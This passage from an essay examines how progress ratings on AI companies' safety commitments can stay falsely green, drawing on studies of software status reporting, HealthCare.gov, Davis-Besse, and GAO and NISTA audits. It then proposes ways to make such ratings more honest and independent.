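| Red rating, or 30 more days at amber | The board's safety committee, within two working days | Give the filter priority for staff and computing power, postpone the release, or approve another safeguard that can pass the same test. | The committee meets every two weeks until the filter passes. |
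| No pass in an outside test by 25 October | Everyone working on the release, on the same day | None, because the release cannot go ahead. | The company announces the delay, and the release waits for a pass. |

The outside test could require the filter to block 99% of an agreed set of harmful requests. If the tester confirms a pass on 20 October, the model can be released on 1 November even if the filter was rated red in September.

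With the ratings in the example, the head of safety would hear about the problem on 1 May and the chief executive in early July. The board's committee would hear at the beginning of August, a month before the filter turned red and three months before the release. Extra engineers might still save the release date then. If the committee heard only when the filter turned red, it would have two months, and new engineers might spend much of that time learning how the filter works.

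The escalation ladder takes up senior people's time. A company with 20 safeguards might have ten at amber for three months, and if the chief executive received ten reports in one week, each would get little attention. The company could reserve the upper steps for safeguards it has listed as essential and let the head of safety deal with the rest.

### Whether tougher consequences make people hide problems

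If a red rating can delay a product or cut a budget, the people who choose the colour have a reason to avoid red. Suppose a manager loses 10 points of reputation for a red rating, but 30 points if they hide the problem and somebody discovers it. If *q* is the chance of discovery, a manager who hides the problem loses 30 × *q* points on average. A manager who cared only about reputation would report the problem only if *q* was above 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%.

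| Company's response to red | Cost of reporting red | Chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary criticism | 10 | 33% |
| Heavy criticism | 20 | 67% |
| Help, with little blame | 3 | 10% |

Most managers also care about safety and honesty, so the real figures would be lower. Still, doubling the penalty for a red rating makes honest reporting harder unless the company also gets much better at finding hidden problems. Research on why people withhold bad news from their managers supports this general worry.

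Karnofsky described similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy, though over capability thresholds rather than progress ratings. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. There is no evidence that pressure changed the decision, but one would expect pressure to have the most effect on a subjective judgement with burdensome consequences.

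Anthropic dealt with part of the problem by choosing a trigger that required less of it. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 without having to decide that the model had crossed the threshold. A report is far less burdensome than a pause, so the company had less reason to argue about whether the condition applied, but the report also offered less protection than a pause would have.

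The American funding rule fits the same pattern. The consequence was severe, and the budget office concluded that no investment met the criteria for it. But the office may simply have disagreed with GAO about the definition, and heavy workloads could explain why agencies skipped their reviews.

The usual reply to the objection is that a company can separate support from punishment, as the British system tries to do. This should make people more willing to report problems, but the separation is never complete. NISTA publishes its red ratings and the press reports them, so a red rating embarrasses a department even when it brings only help. We also can't tell from NISTA's figures whether officials would rate their projects more generously if a red rating led to a budget cut.

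A company can promise that a red rating will not affect anyone's pay or promotion, and discipline only people who deliberately conceal a problem. But it cannot sensibly promise to release a model on time if the model still lacks a filter it needs. Managers, and everyone else whose bonus or shares depend on the release, will know that a red rating could still delay it.

It would be best if a red rating brought engineers, money and senior attention, and only a failed or missing test stopped the release. People might still put pressure on the tester, so the test needs a fixed pass mark and someone independent to run it. But the filter's manager would gain little by reporting green until September, because the filter would still have to pass the test in October, and the team would have had less help and less time to prepare it.

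## Why ratings stay green too long

A rating can stay green for months after the work has gone wrong, even if nobody lies. Suppose an AI company is building a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. The project is in serious trouble, but the board sees a green rating. The table gives four possible explanations.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Status error | The engineers tested the filter only on easy requests, so they honestly believe it works. |
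| Reporting bias | The engineers know the filter is failing but report green, because they expect to fix it before anyone notices. |
| Softening by managers | The engineers report red. Their manager changes this to amber, and the head of department changes amber to green. |
| A misleading indicator | The filter passes its agreed test and everyone reports the result accurately, but the test leaves out the tricks that attackers use. |

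Softening is a form of reporting bias, but it needs separate attention because it can happen even when the engineers are honest. Each cause also needs its own remedy. For example, making staff more candid does not fix a test that leaves out real attacks.

### How error and bias combine

*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports that people tend to expect to finish tasks too early because their plans usually resemble the best case. Even participants who described how a task might go badly largely disregarded those scenarios in predicting their finish time. So a team may give its manager a thoughtful answer about what could go wrong and still not change an unrealistic completion date.

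*The challenge of accurate software project status reporting* (Snow and Keil, 2002) uses a two-stage model to separate honest mistakes from deliberate slanting. A project manager first forms a belief about how the project stands, and any difference between that belief and the truth is status error. The manager then decides what to report, and any difference between the belief and the report is bias.

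In this invented example, a commitment is truly red. Its manager has a 30% chance of wrongly believing it is amber. Whatever the manager believes, there is a 40% chance that they report a rating one step better than that.

| | Reported red | Reported amber | Reported green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Bias only | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Error and bias | 42% | 46% | 12% |

Each fault improves the rating by only one step, so it takes both to turn this red commitment green. That happens 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4).

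*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) calls the combined effect distortion. In its model, distortion can make the reported status very different from the true one, and the amount of distortion depends heavily on how much the manager slants the report. The paper concludes that reliable reports depend on an organisation's culture as well as its managers' skill. Because the model shows only what a given amount of bias would do, other research has to establish how much bias there is.

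Error and bias can also cancel out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, which draws on 14 studies, suggests that pessimists give the most accurate reports because their bias offsets their errors. That would work only where the errors are mostly optimistic, as they seem to be with completion dates.

### How two managers can hide most of the red

In *Project Status Reports*, Ambler recalls a software project that was in serious trouble. He and his colleagues listed the problems bluntly every week. Their project manager summarised this as the team finding the project challenging, and the project manager's boss wrote that the team enjoyed the challenges. The chief information officer then congratulated Ambler on how well the project was going. Ambler calls this softening of reports "green shifting". This is one person's memory of one project, but simple arithmetic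 shows how much damage the same habit could do across a company.

Suppose that 50% of a company's commitments are truly green, 30% amber and 20% red. The teams report these ratings accurately, but each report passes through two managers before it reaches the board. Each manager has a 40% chance of reporting an amber or red commitment as one step better than they were told, and always passes on green ratings unchanged. All these numbers are assumptions.

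| Colour | True share | After the first manager | After the second manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 50% | 62% | 72.4% |
| Amber | 30% | 26% | 20.4% |
| Red | 20% | 12% | 7.2% |

A red commitment reaches the board as red only if both managers pass its rating on unchanged, so the board sees 20% × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2% of commitments as red. A red commitment reaches the board as green if both managers improve its rating, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). An amber commitment reaches the board as green if at least one manager improves its rating, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

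The green share is therefore 50% + (30% × 0.64) + (20% × 0.16) = 72.4%. Of that, 22.4 points are really amber or red, which is 31% of the commitments the board sees as green. This happens even though each manager usually passes on exactly what they heard and never improves a rating by more than one step.

Nobody in this example makes a rating worse, so every red mark that reaches the board is correct. The board should act on red marks at once and spend its checking time on green ones.

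If the teams reported to the board through only one manager, 19% of the green marks would be wrong and no truly red commitment would look green. With both managers, 19% of the green marks would also be wrong if each had a 20% chance of softening a rating instead of 40%. Removing one manager from the reporting chain is probably easier than persuading both to soften ratings half as often.

Real managers are less predictable than those in the example. Some of them correct an over-optimistic team, and a manager who knows that a colleague always exaggerates can allow for it. The example also leaves out the teams' own errors, which would probably add to the number of false green marks.

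### What studies of project managers have found

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, researchers who reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers found that the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse, so more than 40 of every 100 reports would be too optimistic.

In a later journal article on the same research, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil, Smith and colleagues write that the 60% figure came from a simulation model and applies to high-risk projects. The model drew on the opinions of a few risk experts as well as the 56 managers, so the figure is safer to treat as a rough estimate for risky software projects than as a count of false reports.

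*Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, 2009) surveyed 561 project managers about their reports to executives. Projects with better reporting performed better, and optimistic bias made the reporting worse. Managers slanted their reports more when the executive had more power over their careers and when they trusted the executive less. The quality of the executive's communication also affected how much managers slanted their reports.

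In a survey of about 250 people working on state government projects, risk-takers and people with high career ambitions were more likely to misreport a project's status, while people who thought their organisation followed its rules strictly were less likely to do so. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important or lacking in controls.

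Several experiments gave participants a story about a troubled software project and asked whether they would report the problem. People were less willing to report it if they were responsible for it or thought there was enough time left to fix it. The effect of time is a particular problem for traffic-light ratings, because a warning is most useful while there is still time to act, and that is when people are less willing to give one.

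Project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed. One interviewee said that reporting such a project's failure would probably be "career suicide". A commitment still needs a senior owner, but the team should also be able to report to someone whose reputation doesn't depend on the commitment's success.

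When a defective product could hurt people, participants with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news. National culture also seems to affect how willing people are to report problems. Americans were more willing to report a problem if they could blame an outside supplier, but South Koreans were not.

This evidence has limits. The surveys rely on people to admit that they slant their reports, and some won't. The experiments show only what people say they would do in an imaginary situation, where honesty has no consequences. Surveys also can't easily show cause and effect. Distrust may lead managers to misreport, or executives may become less trusting and less open after they catch managers misreporting. The studies date from 2014 or earlier, concern software projects, and often share the same few authors. They are good evidence that optimistic reporting is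 common, but their percentages shouldn't be used directly in a forecast about AI companies.

### HealthCare.gov's 18 warnings

On 1 October 2013, the US government launched HealthCare.gov, a website where people could buy health insurance. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of the site, had received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. That count comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which interviewed 86 people and reviewed thousands of documents. One firm's 11 technical reports went only to technical staff. Recommendations from the consultancy McKinsey went only to senior officials, and the agency's chief technician on the project said he didn't know what McKinsey had found.

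Part of the problem was that senior leaders wrongly believed the work was on schedule, or close enough to finish with a final push. There were so many different technical faults that people without technical training struggled to judge how serious they were.

Staff also held back bad news, mostly because they thought they would succeed in the end and saw little benefit in causing alarm, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. People in the experiments behaved in much the same way, keeping quiet if they thought there was time to fix the problem. Staff were also too busy building the site to brief executives.

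Starting in February 2012, CGI Federal, the main contractor, warned in its weekly status reports that late decisions about what the site should do were delaying the work. But its managers followed the usual chain of command, and later regretted not taking the problem directly to the head of CMS. Negative reports became so common that people stopped reacting to them.

HealthCare.gov's official risk rating lagged behind its problems. Six months before the launch, the department in charge rated the project low risk, according to Health Exec's *GAO*, an account of an audit. Nextgov's *IT Dashboard now rates HealthCare.gov as 'moderately high risk'* (2014) reports that the project was rated medium in July 2013 and moderately high only about six months after the launch. HealthCare.gov was therefore rated medium, not green, when it failed, and it kept that rating for months after a very public failure.

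By the time the rating rose, CMS had already fixed most of the problems customers could see, and the new rating reflected delays to back-end systems. Slow or incomplete ratings were a wider problem, since GAO found in 2016 that seven agencies' rating processes did not focus on active risks.

There was good evidence for a worse rating in July 2013. An early part of the site, which let people create accounts, missed its launch date, and a week later staff had found 105 defects in it. CMS responded by cutting features and, in August, increasing its own staff on the project from 51 to 111. But its leaders never seriously discussed postponing the site's launch. Some staff thought the law fixed that date, but it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014.

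Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. CMS was used to difficult technology projects, and one official recalled a feeling that major projects are always like this. We can't judge how alarming 18 warnings should have been without knowing how many warnings successful projects receive.

Executives can also dismiss bad news they hear. In an experiment with 60 students, described in MIT Sloan Management Review, participants were more likely to treat a negative report as relevant if they found the messenger credible. A follow-up study found that people were more likely to ignore a messenger with no official role in reporting problems. But many auditors told the researchers that executives played down or ignored their reports too, even though auditors have an official role.

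### Corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

In 2002, corrosion that had gone unnoticed for years was discovered at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Leaks had badly damaged the reactor vessel head, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. The plant's safety indicators were reportedly green while the corrosion spread, though this is unconfirmed. GAO concluded that the regulator, the NRC, should have found the corrosion but missed it because its oversight did not produce accurate information about the plant's condition.

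An indicator can be accurate and still fail to measure the danger. For example, an indicator that counts unplanned shutdowns could stay green for years while acid corrodes a reactor vessel, because the reactor can run without interruption until the metal fails. Finding the corrosion requires inspecting the vessel itself.

Bad indicators were only part of the problem at Davis-Besse. In a documentary by Ideastream (2002), the critic David Lochbaum said the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had failed to report earlier signs of trouble to the NRC. He said boric acid deposits on the vessel were so thick in 1998 that staff couldn't see the metal underneath. An NRC official said staff had used crowbars to break them off.

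An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC, the owner and the rest of the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience. The owner had not ensured that safety problems got enough attention, and the NRC's assessments of the reactor had omitted information the agency already had or could have obtained. Senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

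People at the plant had seen the acid, so better indicators alone might not have been enough. A rating system also needs a way for people who notice something odd to affect the colour, even if no official measure covers what they saw.

### When auditors and project teams stop trusting each other

Keil and colleagues studied how well auditing works against misleading reports, using nine software projects in one US state. A state oversight board rated each project green, yellow or red every month and could cut off its funding. When the researchers chose the projects, eight were rated green and one yellow. In 118 interviews with 95 people, they found misreporting on eight of the nine.

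This doesn't mean that eight ratings were wrong, because some of the misreporting was mild, such as answering only the questions the auditors asked. But several of the tactics could easily keep a failing project green:

- One team delivered every release on its due date after removing many of the promised features, without mentioning this in its reports.
- Another reported its project as complete and moved 31 days of unfinished work into later phases, which were too small for the board to oversee.
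- Some teams kept the final deadline in place while moving all the dates leading up to it.

On another project, managers reported delays without explaining them, and the state had paid out half the money for suppliers but received only a tenth of the promised functions.

The researchers describe a cycle of distrust. Auditors ask more questions, which the project team considers unfair or useless, so the team reveals as little as it can. The auditors take this as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence and ask even more questions.

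In one case, an auditor asked whether a project had a schedule for which counties would get the new system next. The team had planned the order a month earlier but hadn't set exact dates. The project manager, who was suspicious of the auditors, just said no, which was defensible on a narrow reading of the question. The head of the agency then heard that the project had no schedule at all.

The study doesn't show that companies should audit less. On one project, the auditors didn't know about the team's tactics and hardly checked its reports, so the misreporting continued. On the project with the unexplained delays, auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense. The reporting then changed, and the auditors eventually reduced their scrutiny.

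The one project with no misreporting also had close scrutiny, and its managers at first resented having auditors at their monthly meetings. But the managers and auditors spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain, and the researchers think this led to honest reporting. The result is encouraging, though it comes from only one project.

It is hard to tell how much auditing contributed to the misreporting, because auditors naturally pay more attention to teams they already distrust. The state also questioned project managers in public meetings, which some found humiliating, so the effect might be weaker in a private company. Keil and colleagues suggest that heavy auditing can increase misreporting, but they leave the idea for others to test.

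### Which causes are likely inside AI companies

These studies cover software projects, and the cases cover a website and a reactor, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Some of the four causes seem more likely among them than others.

Misleading indicators are probably the most serious reason ratings stay green too long. The nuclear industry missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse despite decades of experience with reactors, while AI developers are trying to prevent attacks and failures that may never have happened before. A filter that blocks every request in an agreed test could fail against a trick invented the next day. Anthropic has already run quick tests of biological knowledge that left it unsure how high the real risk was.

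Status error is also likely, particularly in research. A team that has never built a reliable way to detect deception in AI models has no similar project to help it predict how long the work will take. Errors may be worst just before a release, when the people who know most about a safeguard have the least time to check it.

The case for reporting bias is more mixed. Employees have money at stake in a release, and they may know that the chief executive has publicly championed the model that a late safeguard would delay. Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that people who care about safety can feel such pressure too. But many people join safety teams because they worry about the harm AI could do, and the experiments suggest that moral concern makes people more willing to speak up. Anonymous reporting, which Anthropic already allows for suspected breaches of its policy, may also help.

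How much managers soften a report will depend partly on how many of them it passes through. A safety team inside a very large company, such as Google DeepMind's inside Google, may report through more layers than a team at a smaller developer. If Anthropic added colours to its Roadmap, which all its full-time staff can read in full, an engineer who saw a false green could object, which would be impossible if only executives saw the ratings.

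Publishing a rating could add to the pressure to keep it green. Lawyers and press officers would probably want to review it first, and their job is to protect the company from lawsuits and embarrassment. A company could reduce this pressure by letting them correct factual errors and remove sensitive details but not change the colour.

A company could measure how optimistic its ratings are by recording the colour of each commitment three months before the deadline and later comparing it with the result. If 10 of the last 30 commitments it rated green finished late, readers would know to treat green as roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing on time. Even a few unexpected results would show the company which ratings to examine.

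### Ways to make ratings more honest

The evidence for most remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Researchers have usually recommended changes based on the failures they saw, without testing whether the changes work.

The best protection against status error is to test the finished work under realistic conditions. A month before people could start enrolling on HealthCare.gov, CMS asked its contractor for a live demonstration and got pictures of the software instead. The contractor later gave two successful demonstrations, but the site still failed, partly because CMS never finished testing how the site's parts worked together. An AI company should likewise test its filter within the product people will use, with skilled attackers and heavy traffic, before rating it green, rather than rely on a demonstration.

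Executives who want to reduce reporting bias can start by being candid themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that employees are more truthful when they think their superiors are candid with them. An executive who says openly that a release date is doubtful makes it easier for a team to admit that its safeguard is late. The survey of 561 managers supports this approach, although it can't prove that more candid executives would cause more honest reports.

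Announcing that nobody will be blamed is unlikely to be enough. The official leading HealthCare.gov declared a "blame-free zone" in August 2013, less than two months before the launch, when there was too little time left to repair the site. After the launch, staff and contractors began working as one team regardless of employer, and within two months the site worked for large numbers of people. But CMS also brought in new leaders and outside engineers, so more open communication doesn't fully explain the recovery.

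A company could also reward accurate reporting. Working professionals in the United States responded more strongly to promises of such rewards than those in Singapore, so the effect may vary between offices in different countries. The reward should depend on whether the rating was right, because paying people for bad news would encourage false alarms and paying them for green ratings would keep ratings green even longer.

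To prevent softening, executives should hear directly from the people doing the work. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends asking people at several levels, and Ambler suggests visiting the team and using automated reports. The board could also see the team's own colour unchanged, with each manager's colour beside it. If the engineers say red, their manager says amber and the head of department says green, the board can ask why the ratings differ. Managers may also hesitate to raise a rating if they have to explain the change.

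Warnings need to be answered as well as read. A company could keep one list of unresolved warnings about each safeguard and require the safeguard's owner to answer each warning in writing. At HealthCare.gov, such a list would have shown the consultants' findings to both technical staff and senior officials. It could also have shown that many of the reports people had grown tired of were about the same few problems.

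Agreeing at the start what counts as finished helps an audit, as does asking the first questions in private. Choosing some commitments at random makes a team less likely to feel singled out. In the two-manager example, where 31% of the green marks are wrong, an auditor who checked five green marks at random would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one that is wrong.

Auditors can't reveal everything, however. Those in the state study kept their list of more than 100 checks for status reports secret, because they thought teams would otherwise write their reports to fit it. An AI company's auditor could publish the standard, such as blocking 99% of harmful requests, but keep the exact test requests secret. The team would know what it had to achieve but couldn't build a filter that worked only on the test.

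Misleading indicators are the hardest to fix because every existing measure may look fine. Once or twice a year, a company could ask people outside the team to imagine that a disaster happened even though every milestone was green, and to explain how. People tend to disregard pessimistic scenarios when they make predictions, so the company should turn the most plausible ones into new tests, each with an owner and a date. It could publish the untested threats beside the rating so that nobody thinks green means those threats are under control.

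## Who assigns the rating and what independent checks have found

The team doing the work, another department or an outsider can assign the rating. Each option has a drawback, because the people who know most about a project usually have the most to lose from a bad rating.

| Rater | What they can see | What they might gain from a wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the safeguard | Nearly everything, including problems nobody has written down | A green rating protects their reputation and spares them extra scrutiny. |
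| A separate team in the same company | Internal documents, test results and whatever the first team explains | A green rating pleases the executives both teams work for. |
| An outsider with access | Whatever the company agrees to show them | A mild rating may bring them more work from the company. |
| An outsider without access | Published documents, news reports and survey answers | A harsh rating may attract more attention than a mild one. |

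American government audits offer a rare chance to compare raters. The chief information officers who rate federal IT investments don't usually run them, so they resemble the separate team in the second row. But they have a stake in the ratings, because the White House budget office held them accountable for project managers' performance and put their names and photographs beside the investments on its public website.

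### Almost three years without a red rating at the Defense Department

GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012) examined the ratings that six agencies published between June 2009 and March 2012. The Department of Defense had 87 major IT investments at the end of that period and had never rated any of them red. About 85% of its ratings were green.

An agency may have no red ratings for legitimate reasons. Like the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation had none, but it never had more than five investments on the website, and most were already in routine operation. But three of the Defense Department's green-rated investments were in obvious trouble.

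| System | Problems reported in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Air Force accounting system | Two years late, and about $500 million over an original estimate of $1.1 billion |
| Army finance system | Ten months late, with users reporting inaccurate data |
| Army supply system | About two years late, and about $300 million over an original estimate of $3.9 billion |

The department's published comment on the Army supply system was "no outstanding issues or concerns."

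Defense officials told GAO that the overruns were small compared with the department's total IT spending. They also said that the delays should be judged against the seven years its large IT programmes took on average, and that each programme had a plan for reducing its risks. But under the department's own guidance, staff should compare a programme with its own budget and schedule. Almost any single project's failure would look minor against the whole department's spending. Staff should also reassess a risk after carrying out the plan to reduce it, so having a plan is no reason to lower the risk rating.

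Slides from the department's 2011 rating exercise suggest another motive. They mentioned a need to "balance" the ratings and warned that yellow or red could lead to a review by the White House budget office. Officials also reserved red for investments that the department had already restructured or cancelled, or planned to, so a red rating could come too late to warn anyone.

GAO had a strong case for concluding that the department was masking significant risks, because the delays and overruns had already happened. The slides don't prove, however, that anyone changed a colour to avoid a review. The department agreed to reconsider how it assigned ratings. By April 2015, it gave red ratings to five of the 25 investments in GAO's next sample.

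Five of the six agencies told GAO that publishing the ratings had improved the quality of their data. At one, project managers were surprised by how much the public could see, which motivated staff to provide accurate and timely figures. Another agency worried that regular scrutiny could lead managers to "perform to the test" rather than manage their projects well.

### How GAO rated 95 investments itself

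For its 2016 audit, GAO assigned its own colour ratings to 95 investments at 15 agencies and compared them with the agencies' ratings for April 2015. At least 80% of each investment's planned spending that year was for development. GAO picked April because its audit began that month, which left agencies little time to adjust their ratings in response.

GAO started with each project team's risk register, a list of things that could go wrong. It combined the team's own estimates of how likely each risk was and how much damage it would do, then gave the risk a score:

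| Level of risk | Points |
|---|---|
| Very low | 0 |
| Low | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 |
| High | 9 |
| Very high | 27 |

An average below 3 was green, 3 to just under 9 was yellow, and 9 or more was red. GAO's worked example has ten risks, of which five are very low, one is low, two are moderate, one is high and one is very high. They total 43 points, so the average is 4.3 and the investment is yellow. Points rise steeply with the level of risk, so a long list of trivial risks can't easily cancel out a serious one.

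GAO then lowered an investment's rating by one step if more than half of its projects had red cost or schedule figures, which changed eight ratings. It lowered a ninth, for a military communications network, because the network's cost had risen steeply and it had performed poorly in operational tests.

GAO's colour matched the agency's 22 times. GAO found more risk than the agency did 60 times and less risk 13 times.

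| Agency's rating | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

The agencies' green ratings look especially doubtful, since GAO agreed with only 10 of the 61 and would have rated 23 red. The obvious explanation is that the agencies were too generous.

The agencies' ratings barely helped predict which investments GAO would rate red. GAO gave red to 38% of the investments that agencies rated green, 41% of those they rated yellow and 33% of those they rated red. A gentler scale alone would not explain this, because the 12 investments that agencies rated red should then have been the worst of all, and GAO should have rated nearly all of them red too. It rated eight of them yellow.

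The number of matches was also no better than chance. If GAO had assigned its 15 green, 44 yellow and 36 red ratings at random, it would have matched the agencies' ratings about 24 times, slightly more than the actual 22. So at least one set of ratings was a poor guide to risk, or the two sets measured very different things.

### Why the auditors may have been wrong

GAO acknowledges that rating risk takes a lot of judgement and that the chief information officers may have had information GAO lacked. It says it meant its method only to give a standard view across agencies, not to tell them how to rate their own investments.

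The method also relied on lists of risks that the project teams wrote and scored themselves. Department of Homeland Security officials said teams sometimes score a risk higher to get managers' attention. A team that did this would have looked worse to GAO than an equally troubled team that didn't.

The number of risks a team lists also affects the rating, even when the project is just as likely to fail. If the team in GAO's worked example left out its six smallest risks, the other four would average 10.5 points and the rating would turn red. If it added ten very low risks instead, the average would fall to 2.15 and the rating would turn green.

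A project at the Department of Commerce shows how this could mislead an auditor. The department rated it yellow, and had considered red, because the team wasn't open about its work and had listed only generic risks. GAO rated it green because the listed risks were low and the project was close to its planned cost and schedule. The department's doubts seem more sensible, since the listed risks could be low only because the team hadn't identified its real problems.

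In other cases, GAO's worse rating is easier to defend. The Treasury rated a payment system green because the project was well run and had so far kept its risks from turning into problems. That record is evidence for a green rating, but the project's own team had scored 20 of its 26 risks as high, and two of them indicated a high probability of delay. Amber might have been a fair compromise.

The two raters may disagree about a project even when they give it the same colour. The Department of the Interior rated a wildfire reporting system yellow because required documents were missing, while GAO rated it yellow because the website showed large differences from the planned cost and schedule.

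An earlier GAO audit, in 2013, found that 53 of 80 ratings (66%) were consistent with the investment's risk, 20 were partly consistent and seven were inconsistent. Agreement in the 2016 audit was 23%. The ratings didn't necessarily get worse, because the audits covered different investments and the 2013 test of being "consistent" with a risk is probably easier to meet than matching a colour.

The best way to settle whose ratings were right would be to see which of the 95 investments finished on time, within budget and in working order. The 2016 audit compared ratings only with other ratings, so it gives good reason to distrust the agencies' green marks but doesn't show that 60 of the agencies' ratings were wrong.

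### Old ratings and the agencies' objections

Some of the disagreement arose because agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in April 2015, including all 25 at the Department of Defense, which updated its ratings only twice a year. GAO's assessments matched 31% of the ratings that agencies had updated and 13% of those they hadn't. If GAO had used the Defense Department's June ratings instead, the total number of matches would have risen from 22 to 28, still less than a third of the 95 ratings.

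The Environmental Protection Agency said it had not updated its one rating because the project was in flux and a review would not have been useful. But an old rating is likely to be wrong when a project is changing quickly. The Department of Education updated a rating only if the project's status had changed enough. That saves work, but readers can't tell whether an unchanged rating was checked or ignored. Publishing the date of the last check would solve this.

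The Department of Homeland Security reviewed investments rated red every month, yellow ones every quarter and green ones twice a year. This put the most effort into known problems, but an investment wrongly rated green could go six months without another review. An AI company using such a schedule could add a few surprise checks of safeguards rated green.

Approval can also take months. One agency in the GAO's 2012 audit needed 90 to 120 days to prepare and update its ratings. If an AI company took that long, a rating based on tests in January might not appear until May.

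GAO compared agencies' ratings with its own. Six of the agencies based their ratings on whether teams followed good procedures, such as keeping an up-to-date list of risks, without considering how serious those risks were. GAO's ratings matched only two of their 14. A seventh agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, left risk out of its ratings, and GAO's matched one of its nine. An AI company could make the same mistake as the six agencies by rating a safeguard green because all its documents are complete.

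Twelve of the 15 agencies that received recommendations generally agreed or made no comment. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency objected. The Defense Department said its process already took risk into account, but GAO had found more risk than the department did in 19 of its 25 investments. The Environmental Protection Agency argued that a disagreement over one investment, which it rated yellow and GAO rated red, didn't mean its process ignored risk. GAO partly accepted this fair objection but kept its recommendation because the agency might still be understating the risk.

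In response to the recommendations, the seven agencies and the Office of Personnel Management eventually changed their methods to include specific risks, according to GAO. Confirming this took a long time in some cases. The Department of Health and Human Services said it had introduced a new method in January 2016 but didn't submit the guidance that showed this until October 2023.

The budget office dropped its rule that agencies must update their ratings every month. GAO, which had recommended more frequent updates, then checked whether agencies made them at least twice a year. It marked the recommendation to the Department of Homeland Security as implemented after finding that the department had met this easier standard for 82 of its 97 investments. Four of the other 15 had gone a whole year without an update.

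An agency can also avoid a bad rating by deciding that a project doesn't belong on the list. GAO's 2013 audit found that the Department of Energy had reclassified several supercomputers as facilities and the Department of Commerce had reclassified its satellite ground systems, so neither appeared on the website any longer. GAO thought both were clearly IT, but the departments disagreed. Whatever their reasons, an independent rater of AI commitments should be able to check what a company has left off its list as well as the colours it has chosen.

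### Who rates British major projects

The British government combines self-ratings with independent ones. Each major project has a senior responsible owner, the official who answers for its success. NISTA normally publishes the owner's last quarterly rating of the year in its annual report. But if, in the past six months, NISTA has actively supported the project or the project has had an independent review, NISTA publishes its own rating instead.

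The totals for March 2026 (29 green, 109 amber, 34 red and 17 exempt) combine the owners' ratings with NISTA's. The annual report doesn't show how many came from each, so readers can't tell from the totals whether owners are more generous than NISTA.

Separate totals for NISTA's ratings and the owners' ratings would be of limited help. NISTA gives red projects the most support and scrutiny, so the projects it rates itself are probably more troubled than most. Its ratings would therefore look harsher than the owners' even if every owner was honest.

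A fair comparison needs both ratings for the same project at the same time. The Department for Transport (DfT, 2025) published both for its major projects as of March 2024, listing the rating by the IPA, NISTA's predecessor, alongside the owner's. An AI company could do the same and add a sentence explaining any difference.

The British system also checks some green ratings less closely than red ones. If a project's owner rates it green and it seems to be going well, NISTA has less reason to step in, so it is more likely to publish the owner's rating. NISTA's Early Warning System may catch problems in some of these projects, but it relies on data from the departments, so it may miss problems they don't know about.

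NISTA's ratings aren't fully independent either. Its experts help some of the projects it rates, which gives them a motive to believe their help is working. A company would create the same conflict if it hired an outsider both to improve a safeguard and to rate it. It could avoid the conflict by giving the two jobs to different people.

### Who rated the Lower Thames Crossing green

The Lower Thames Crossing shows why the rater's name should appear beside the colour. The project's own senior responsible owner rated it green, although it reportedly slipped to amber. According to Highways Magazine (2026), that role moved in 2025 from National Highways, the government company that runs England's main roads, to DfT itself. The owner is directly accountable to the department's director general for roads, according to DfT's *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Lower Thames Crossing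 project*. The department was therefore rating its own project, but a reader could easily mistake the green rating for NISTA's opinion.

The government cited the extra £1.66 billion of public money and its chosen financial model, in which a private company would finish the crossing and take over the existing one at Dartford. These reasons are relevant, and the owner probably knew more about the funding and the negotiations than any outsider did.

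However, money removes only some of the risks to a tunnel and a new road. DfT's *Lower Thames Crossing (LTC) accounting officer assessment summary (February 2026)* explains that the department had recently reset the project's cost baseline. If the owner used the new baseline in March, earlier cost increases would not have counted against the rating.

*Fragile Lower Thames Crossing funding position spelled out in DfT review* (Stonham, 2026) reports that the same assessment identified several major threats to delivery. The assessment also found that the project would be low value for money under all three funding options. Low value is no reason to deny the project a green rating, because a government can deliver a poor investment on time and within budget. The threats to delivery matter more, and a useful explanation of the rating would have listed each one and whether the new money had dealt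 with it.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending, may also check the crossing from outside the department. In a letter of 6 July 2026, published as the NAO's *Lower Thames Crossing* (2026), its head said he expected to examine and report on the project but had not decided when. If the report appears only after most of the money has been spent, it will help future projects more than this one.

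### What outside scorecards of AI companies can see

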